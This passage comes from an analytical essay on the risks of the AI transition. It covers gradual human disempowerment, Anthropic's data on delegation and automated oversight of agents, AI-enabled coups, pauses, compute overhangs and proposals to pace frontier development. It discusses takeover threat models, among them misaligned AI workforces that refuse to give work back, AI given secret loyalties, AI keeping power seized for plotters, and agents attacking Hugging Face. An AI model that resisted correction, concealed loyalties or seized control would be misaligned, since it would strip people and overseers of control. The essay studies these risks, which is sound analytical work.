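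How much this story depends on misaligned AI is debatable. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of early training, and an AI executive that understood and shared its owners' interests would surely warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. But the story could also work with more faithful AI. Each company's directors might tell their AI to stop consulting them because consultation is slow and their rivals have given it up. They would all prefer that every company kept consulting, but any company that did so alone would fall behind. The AI would be following instructions, but the directors would know less each year about the results.

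Kulveit and colleagues assume the least about the AI. They argue that society can drift away from human interests even when every system does what its user specified. In the tax authority example, taxpayers would have lost their protection even if the AI had no goals of its own.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI could worsen policy myopia, the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting hidden risks. If AI ranked problems by how much attention they attract, governments would spend their money and their best staff on one emergency after another, and would lose the people who knew how to prevent emergencies. Deliberation would then look like a slow and expensive way to reach a worse decision, so officials would delegate more to AI. Meanwhile the AI would keep applying the values that people gave it years earlier,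 even if most of them had since changed their minds. This requires AI that pursues a poor substitute for human welfare, much as in the first half of Christiano's essay, but not AI that plots against anyone.

Sahoo puts this into an equation. If C is people's capacity to question and change the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions they delegate, then

C<sub>next year</sub> = C<sub>this year</sub> × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09),

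where the 0.09 applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. An agency that delegates half its decisions but keeps its staff in practice would lose half its capacity in about 17 years. If it let their skills go unused, it would take only five.

In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point at which rebuilding is feasible after about 18 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions delays this to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of agencies that work on prevention delays it to about 38. These figures deserve little weight. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall. One of the studies Sahoo cites for the rate at which unused skills fade, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", is about short-term memory and argues against decay over time. Sahoo's distinction between having a right to overrule AI and being able to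 exercise it well is more useful. The finance minister in the earlier example still had the right but could no longer exercise it well. Sahoo also notes that an appeals process can make matters worse if it reassures people while other AI systems decide the appeals.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither superintelligence nor misaligned AI. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the proverbial frog that stays in slowly heating water because no moment is much hotter than the last. Most writers on existential risk have instead imagined a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power.

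Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake news and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments respond with surveillance, which makes people trust them even less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle, since people who distrust their government and have lost their jobs are easier to manipulate. Most of the damage comes from human criminals, governments, and companies that adopt AI faster than workers can adjust.

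Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment in that no single step is alarming enough to stop the process, but it ends with society breaking down. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, society may keep functioning very efficiently, though no longer for people's benefit. A government that only stored food and backed up its power grid would be preparing for a breakdown and doing nothing to prevent this second outcome. Christiano's essay includes both, since a long, orderly decline can end in a sudden chain of failures.

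### The premises that carry the weight

Gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing human work rather than assisting it. An institution can greatly reduce its staff without making the remaining employees dispensable. If the tax authority's last 2,500 employees understand the system and can stop it, each of them has more power than any of the original 20,000 did, but if they only approve what it recommends, they have almost none. Counting jobs is therefore not enough to tell whether the remaining employees are dispensable, and Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful replacement as a question for further research.

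The argument also requires that those who hold back lose ground to competitors, and it matters how much they lose. Take two companies of equal size, only one of which keeps human oversight. If that company grows by 8 percent a year and its rival by 10, it still has 41 percent of their combined business after 20 years, which people could probably live with. If it grows by 5 percent a year and its rival by 20, its share falls to about 34 percent in five years and 6.5 percent in 20. The same applies to countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say.

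If caution carries a given disadvantage, a longer transition gives the less cautious companies and countries more years to pull ahead. But it also gives everyone more time to agree on limits that bind them all (Section 4). A faster transition might also make the disadvantage larger. Christiano thinks the problems he describes get worse when progress is relatively fast, though he fears them even if people have several years. The danger of piecemeal delegation is therefore a reason to distrust small steps, but a much weaker reason to hurry.

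Finally, the loss of control has to be irreversible. Otherwise people could notice their mistake and take back control, though with some harm done. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done. The AI workforce could also stop them from changing course, because AI systems that did not want the change would be doing almost everything in the world.

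Some of those obstacles are more permanent than others. A country that has lost its tax auditors can train new ones, even if it takes ten years and a lot of lost revenue. An AI workforce that refuses to give up its work is a much harder problem, but such a workforce would be misaligned. Obedient AI would hand the work back when told to, and might even train its human replacements. If the AI stays obedient, the most likely obstacle to taking the work back is other people. The owners of automated companies, and governments that no longer need their citizens, might have the power to keep things as they are and good reasons to use it.

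## What could halt or reverse the loss of human control

Obedient AI could end human control only if people handed over decisions as well as work and then couldn't take them back. Workers, voters and lawmakers would also have to fail to stop the process. Whatever people still had afterward, such as shares in AI companies or their own AI advisers, would have to be too little to give them a say. Critics can dispute any of these conditions, and the argument is much stronger on some than on others.

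### How much work AI has taken over

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern its own staff. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is AL4 on a scale Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

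Anthropic based these figures on internal records, such as messages between employees, which is probably better than asking people how much they use AI. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of that kind for its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. But Anthropic still decided what to count and how to grade it, and it calls the index a prototype. Outsiders may soon be able to check the results. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organizations about the same access to its systems and data as its employees have.

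An AI developer is not a typical employer, and there is less evidence from other companies. Anthropic's *Economic Index* found in September 2025 that businesses that had built Claude into their own software used it for automation about 77 percent of the time, handing over a task instead of working through it with the model. The share was about half on Anthropic's consumer website. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of AI agent use had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

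These figures show that people are delegating quickly in software. They are much weaker evidence of delegation in courts, schools and tax offices. Some of the AI tasks they count may also be ones that nobody would have done before.

### Doing the work and having the last word

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026. Yet in August, Claude led only 26 percent of the company's research and development. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that AI can write most of the code while people still direct much of the work. A researcher who no longer has to write code can direct more projects, and so may gain authority by delegating.

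Supervisors have real authority only if they would notice a bad decision and could stop it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to ask most users for permission before taking certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, and suggests that approving them can become a habit.

The 97 percent approval rate could come from either careful or careless review. Suppose Claude makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A careful user who rejects only those 30 approves 97 percent. A user who rejects 3 percent at random also approves 97 percent, but stops only about one harmful request on average. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of human review with "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode did at least as well as the users on every measure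 tested.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans. Users who want to review actions themselves now have to change the setting. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more changes to their code, though they may have been more productive to begin with. This is a small real-world example of the pattern that the tax authority illustrates in Section 7. The change saved time and, on the company's own evidence, made mistakes no more likely, but it also took people out of a decision they used to make.

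However, users may have changed how they supervise AI tools. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the tool work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. If they interrupt at the right moments, they may have better control than a beginner who approves everything. But to do that they must be able to tell when something looks wrong, which they may have learned from doing the work themselves.

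Human oversight also gets harder as the number of agents grows. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases a week reach a person. If each flagged transcript took an hour to read, reading them all would require 2,500 full-time employees. Anthropic's staff can still overrule the agents in the cases they see, but software selects those cases.

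Handing over work to AI can lead to handing over authority, but it doesn't always. People can delegate a great deal and keep control as long as they set the goals and can recognize bad results. But checking results is also work, and the pressures that lead people to delegate other tasks lead them to delegate this one too.

### Whether people could take the work back

People can lose some skills without losing control. Sailors who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but they still know where they want to go and whether they have arrived. Similarly, a tax authority could stay in control if its staff forgot how to do arithmetic by hand, but not if nobody could tell an honest audit from a politically motivated one.

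Skills of that kind can recover if enough people still have them. Suppose the tax authority wants 8,000 human auditors again, and each experienced auditor can train one newcomer every three years. Ignoring retirements, the number of auditors then doubles every three years. The authority would need nine years if it started with 1,000 auditors and 18 years if it started with 125. Halving the remaining group adds only three years to the recovery, but if no auditors remain, nobody can train new ones. This is a reason to keep at least a small group practicing the skill.

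Sahoo, whose simulation leaves out training, gives a different reason to doubt that institutions would recover. An agency could in theory rebuild its expertise, but this would have to compete for money with whatever crisis was in the news and with AI that already did the job more cheaply, so no sensible manager would pay for it. This is a good reason to expect that agencies will not rebuild by themselves, but governments sometimes pay for capacity they hope not to need, such as peacetime armies and oil reserves. They would have to see human expertise as the same kind of reserve, preferably before they had lost it.

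### What people do when they rely on AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about institutions, but people can correct institutions only if they understand their situation and know what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that AI was interfering with either in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website from one week in December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their moral judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, somebody who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might submit an AI-written public comment that does not express their view.

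Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In some of these, Claude told users they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting that they sent a message Claude had written. They found that people had acted on distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in about 1 in 5,600. These are probably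 underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The evidence that people are delegating quickly therefore comes largely from different parts of life than the evidence that AI is distorting their judgment.

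The study can't show whether a society is losing control. It covers one company's consumer product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't track whether a person becomes more dependent over several months. More importantly, a society can lose control even if its individual members don't, and vice versa. Citizens might understand exactly what was happening to their country but have no power to change it. A country where many people took bad advice from chatbots might still have a government that answered to its voters.

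Two findings still cast doubt on the hope that people will correct the problem by themselves. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The reasons are unclear, since different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Users also approved of these conversations at a higher rate than average, so a company that relied on such ratings to improve its product could make the problem worse while its customers became happier. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may also simply want to defer to somebody else.

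People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI alone. If the human members of these teams mostly pass on what AI tells them, an office could be full of people whose work no longer expresses human values. Laws that only require a company to employ people would not prevent this.

### Whether people would resist

Critics from the social sciences have asked why nobody in these scenarios fights back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms include only feedback that makes the loss of control worse. For example, a company that automates gets richer and then lobbies for more automation. But if automation also makes people angry, and they strike, sue or vote for restrictions, their resistance slows further automation.

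Jedlička's examples start with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Opponents of AI development have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train their models. The ballot measures against data centers in November 2026 (Section 2) may partly be another example. Jedlička admits that the protests so far are too small to stop the spread of AI. He thinks they could grow, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

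The historical cases are clear evidence that people resist new technology, but weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also overstates how much the scenarios leave out, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize, and they give reasons to doubt that this would be enough. One is the corporate lobbying covered in Section 7. Another is that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether effective resistance would come before companies and governments gain these powers.

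Workers may be best able to resist the transition to AI when they have the least reason to. Suppose a company's work consists of 100 essential tasks, and AI does 80. The people who do the other 20 can still shut the company down by striking, and they may even have more power than before, since there are fewer of them to organize. Once AI can do the last 20 tasks at a reasonable cost, they lose that power almost at once. In the wage model from Section 7, pay rises while AI takes over the first tasks and collapses near the end. If the power to strike follows the same path, it will be greatest when workers are well paid.

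People could use their power while they have it to secure legal protections, which last longer than strikes. For example, a legislature could forbid employers to fire anyone on the decision of AI alone. Employers could easily obey such a law without changing much, by having a manager approve the AI's recommendations. A manager who has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the figures for Claude Code suggest that the manager might approve most of them without much scrutiny. The law would protect employees better if managers had to give their own reasons and employees could challenge those reasons in court.

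Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. The Chinese example is less encouraging, because a party can control AI firmly without giving ordinary people more influence. Even if cautious countries lost ground to the others, they could still help them later. For example, a country that kept its human auditors could help train another country's.

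Beliefs about the future can also change it. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed warning could then prevent the disaster it predicts, or help cause it, as when people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take (Section 7).

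In the alternative he imagines, society divides into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or their independence to it. The conflict could become violent. If the authorities suppressed an uprising, they might entrench the existing order for decades, and a successful revolution might put somebody worse in charge. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out with little warning.

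Resistance is a reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly. However, a long transition gives people more time to resist but also gives hostile groups more time to form. Anyone who relies on conflict to prevent disempowerment also has to consider the danger of that conflict.

### Owning the machines

If AI does all the work, people might still have influence because they own the companies that use it. Shareholders receive the profits and can replace the directors. On this view, most people would be like wealthy retirees, who have no job but still have plenty of choices.

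Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterargument by Millidge, who compared today's owners to the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If old and new assets start out equal in value, and the old grow by 3 percent a year while the new grow by 20 percent, the owners of the old assets will have about 18 percent of the total after ten years and less than 5 percent after 20.

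Owners can avoid the aristocrats' mistake by investing in everything, including the new companies, but only if those companies sell shares to the public. This also helps mainly those who are already rich. Suppose every investment earns 20 percent a year and prices stay the same. Someone with $50,000 and no other income might need to spend the whole $10,000 return every year, and would still have $50,000 after 20 years. Someone with $50 million who spent $1 million a year would have about $1.7 billion. People as a whole would still own the economy, but most would have almost no say in running it.

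Owners also need courts and police to enforce their rights. If courts and police no longer depended on human support, owners might keep those rights only as long as the government was willing to respect them. Shareholders could also keep their legal vote but lose control in practice if they couldn't understand what the company was doing.

Redistribution would spread wealth more widely, but a government that pays everybody's income gains power over them (see Section 7). Giving citizens shares instead of an annual payment could reduce this problem. A government that can tax can also take back shares, but confiscation would be a single, obvious act that millions of owners could oppose, whereas a government could cut an annual payment too gradually for anybody to resist.

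### AI advisers

Another proposal, from Kulveit and colleagues, is to develop "AI delegates" that would represent a person's interests faithfully and act fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A delegate could read a 3,000-page bill overnight and tell a small business owner which two paragraphs would ruin her. It could also find thousands of others in the same position and help them negotiate together. Delegates would remove much of the pressure to choose between human influence and speed.

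The difficulty is making sure the delegate is faithful. The results from Claude's website suggest that if companies train delegates to win their users' approval, some delegates will agree with users who need to be challenged. An adviser that replaced its user's values with better ones would be a problem too. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI that does it for them may leave them with less control over their lives. A good delegate might therefore have to ask questions that its user would prefer to skip.

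Even a perfect AI delegate is limited by its user's bargaining power. If employers no longer need workers and governments no longer need taxpayers, advice alone will not make them listen to people who have nothing to offer or withhold. Delegates would be most valuable early in the transition, when people could still use their votes and their work to obtain lasting protections.

### Remedies and what they cost

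Besides the economic and legal measures in Section 7, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that researchers track how much popular culture AI produces, how close people's relationships with AI become, and whether elections still change policy. It also proposes that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may own, and tax revenue from AI, spending some of the money on keeping people in important jobs. To strengthen human influence directly, the paper recommends faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and rules that would make AI produce work people can understand.

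*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that limits on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, and that the more companies have to give up, the harder they will try to get around the limits. Limits also need international agreement, because countries compete with one another (Section 7). The paper therefore treats most such limits as temporary measures. For the longer run, it calls for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep a whole civilization of people and AI systems serving human values, but it says that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

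Sahoo is more willing to accept inefficiency. Sahoo would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation even if AI could make them better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. Different regions and generations would hold their own continuing debates about values. Sahoo would also restrict corporate political speech and some movements of money, so that companies made rich by AI could not easily buy political influence. Because these measures are deliberately inefficient, they would be hard to sustain against competitors who don't adopt them.

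Cheaper measures have a better chance of lasting. Suppose the tax authority lets AI carry out all 100,000 of its yearly audits but employs 200 human auditors to repeat 1,000 of them, chosen at random. At $100,000 each, the auditors cost $20 million a year, and the authority still gets the extra revenue from automation. If a minister has 300 critics audited without good reason, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditors would also stay in practice and could train others. At the rate in the earlier example, they could rebuild a staff of 8,000 in about 16 years.

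This would work only if the minister could not influence the choice of cases or silence auditors who found something wrong. It would also replace only one of the protections the old staff provided. The 200 could report an abuse after it happened, but they could not refuse to carry it out, which the thousands of human auditors before them could have done.

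## What faster, interrupted or more concentrated transitions would risk

A gradual transition would be dangerous even with safeguards like the tax authority's random audits. But that is a reason to choose another course only if the other course is safer. Alternatives include moving faster, letting only one or a few projects build advanced AI, and stopping for a while and then resuming.

### Moving fast

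A fast transition leaves less time for the dangers described in the earlier sections to build up, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct mistakes.

The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long corrections take. OpenAI's pauses to repair its training systems each lasted about two weeks or less. The government was much slower. The first deadline under the White House accord comes more than five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. At that speed, a government could respond to about four problems in a row during a two-year takeoff. During a four-month takeoff, developers might still make several repairs, but the government would not finish its first response. Governments might act faster in an emergency, and AI could help with the repairs, but people would have little time to check its work.

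A fast takeoff may also give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. The people in charge of the project could then dominate everyone else if their AI obeys them, and if it doesn't, there may be no comparable system that could stop it. Speed is therefore reasonable mainly for people who think more time would do little for safety, or that the years of waiting would be very dangerous.

### One project or a few

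Governments could slow the race and the spread of dangerous capabilities by limiting who may build advanced AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes, in a footnote, a proposal from OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that major governments could set up one project for many existing developers to join. In the race model of Section 4, a project with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. Having fewer separate projects would also leave thieves with fewer targets.

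But if there were only one project, everyone would depend on it. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of building a seriously flawed system, independently of the others. If any flawed system can cause a catastrophe, the risk is 41 percent with five projects and 10 percent with one. If sound systems can contain flawed ones when they are in the majority, a catastrophe requires at least three flawed systems out of five, and the risk with five projects falls to about 0.9 percent. So the case for a single project depends on whether sound systems can defend people against flawed ones. In practice, developers use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes, so having several projects is less safe than the 0.9 percent figure implies.

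Concentration also makes it easier for somebody to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, like the 500 officials in Section 7. AI could replace those soldiers and officials. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum summary of the report, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters and says that even established democracies are at risk.

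A head of state might, for example, replace soldiers with machines that obey him rather than the law. A developer might give its AI a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, then sell the system to the army. Or a few senior people might keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to gain influence until they could stage a coup. This last route is much easier if there is only one AI project, but it remains possible with many, since a handful of executives could control access to the best model within one company.

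To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier AI with several groups that could check one another. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures give up some of the benefits of concentration, because every additional group with access is another possible source of leaks.

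A plot by people could also end with AI in charge. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it might keep the power. A single project might take more care to prevent misaligned AI, but its leaders would undo this benefit if they then attempted a coup.

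### How a pause can build an overhang

The overhang mentioned in Section 2 can form when a rule limits what developers may train while they continue to get more money, more or better chips, and better algorithms.

Suppose governments banned training runs above a certain size for two years. At the old rates that Pilz and colleagues reported (Section 5), AI chips would supply twice as much computation per dollar by the end of the ban, and better algorithms would need only about a sixth as much computation for the same result. Together, these would make the same budget go about 13 times as far. Once the ban ended, developers might make two years' progress in the few months it takes to train one large model, though they would be no further ahead than if they had never stopped.

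If research on algorithms stopped too, a budget would go only twice as far. If chips also stopped improving and nobody stockpiled them or saved up money, there would be no overhang. A reader of *Short timelines* thought governments could coordinate chip factories more easily than software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries. But on these figures most of the overhang comes from algorithms, which are much harder to control. Existing AI models could even keep improving algorithms during the pause. Stopping research on algorithms would also slow progress on safety, because work on capabilities often teaches people something about it.

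A short pause builds very little overhang. At the same rates, a six-week pause would let the same budget buy about 16 percent more effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. Governments could also end a long pause in stages. If, after two years, they let developers double their effective computation no more than once every three months, developers would need about 20 months to use up the overhang, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. But governments would have to enforce this limit when the pressure to catch up was strongest.

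Companies can create a similar problem by holding back finished models. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. The public would then face a sudden jump in capabilities whenever a company released what it had. Until then, only a few people inside the company would have those capabilities, which would help any of them who wanted to seize power.

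Some people conclude that developers should use up any overhang now. One reader of *Short timelines* imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival if companies hold back and none if they speed up. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal, and speeding up raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. Averaged across the two worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent if companies speed up and 3 percent if they hold back.

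This conclusion depends on expecting restraint to achieve little. Suppose restraint gives a 30 percent chance of a good outcome in the hard world and 40 percent in the other, while speeding up gives 10 and 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, restraint is better, by 35 percent to 30.

### Other ways a pause can backfire

An overhang is one of 14 ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In his most extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers and nobody can control those models any longer.

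Development might also move elsewhere instead of stopping. Researchers could work in secret, or less careful companies and less cooperative countries could take over the work. If the pause exempted national security, development would shift to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Countries that signed an international agreement might cheat, or clash over accusations of cheating. Even the demand for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic value and make countries compete harder.

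A pause could also use up public support. If it came too early, people might see it as pointless and refuse a later pause that they needed. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no disaster followed, those who had warned of disaster would lose credibility. Some campaigners might become violent, and attitudes might become too polarized for careful legislation. AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

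Badly designed rules might also make companies spend time on paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real risks. Enforcement might require so much surveillance and control that society becomes more totalitarian. A moratorium meant to be brief might become permanent, so that people never get the benefits of superintelligence.

Finally, the wait itself could do harm, because people would face the dangers of existing AI for longer (Section 3). A pause might also cause a recession, and people who no longer expected the economy to grow might fight harder over existing wealth.

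Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some remedies for one would make another worse. Stricter enforcement, for instance, would make cheating harder but require more of the surveillance he fears. Several of the harms come from campaigning for a pause and could occur even if no pause followed. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign might also do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

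### Proposals to pace the frontier

Many people in the industry want to control the speed of AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

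The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. This allowed people with quite different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new controls would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

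Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

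Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

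Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom, by contrast, argues for "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on the assumption that safety work goes fastest once AGI exists. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models, there is less reason to hurry toward AGI.

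An extra year or two may be hard to get. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep the lead by restricting China's access to chips and preventing the theft and unauthorized distillation of American models.

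Those restrictions may make it harder to reach an agreement with China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, so the leading companies did not unite against him as Bostrom feared they would. But Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

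### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept outside evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could also block the training or use of models whose capabilities had advanced faster than their safety. Amodei wants this law instead of a pause, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable. He prefers thresholds based on capability to limits on computing power, but he does not say where the thresholds should be.

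Regulators can check compliance with a limit on computing power fairly easily, but a fixed limit allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve. A limit on capability does not become outdated in this way, but regulators would have to rely on tests that a deceptive model might pass.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its successor with no human involvement.

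A wait of this kind slows development most when AI has made development fast. Suppose that each generation of models takes nine months to develop, and that a developer must use the latest generation to start on the next. A three-month wait increases the time between generations from nine months to 12. If AI cuts development time to one month, the same wait increases the interval from one month to four, and the developer produces three generations a year instead of 12. The actual effect would be smaller, because the developer could continue its research with older models. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models a little at a time, so that none was much more capable than the last, unless regulators added the improvements together.

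Anthropic has begun to follow some of these ideas on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. It is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

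The delay is at least six weeks, nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. That is a real sacrifice, but it does not mean the frontier has slowed. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18.

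Some critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so their approval might only make dangerous development look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

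Other critics think the plan gives too much power to regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop AI development. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep out competitors. If he is right, the plan would create some of the same dangers as a single project.

Anthropic's support for a strong law is also in some doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of the essay, but he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have done none of the sensible things Amodei describes. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and, except where catastrophe was imminent, restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models.

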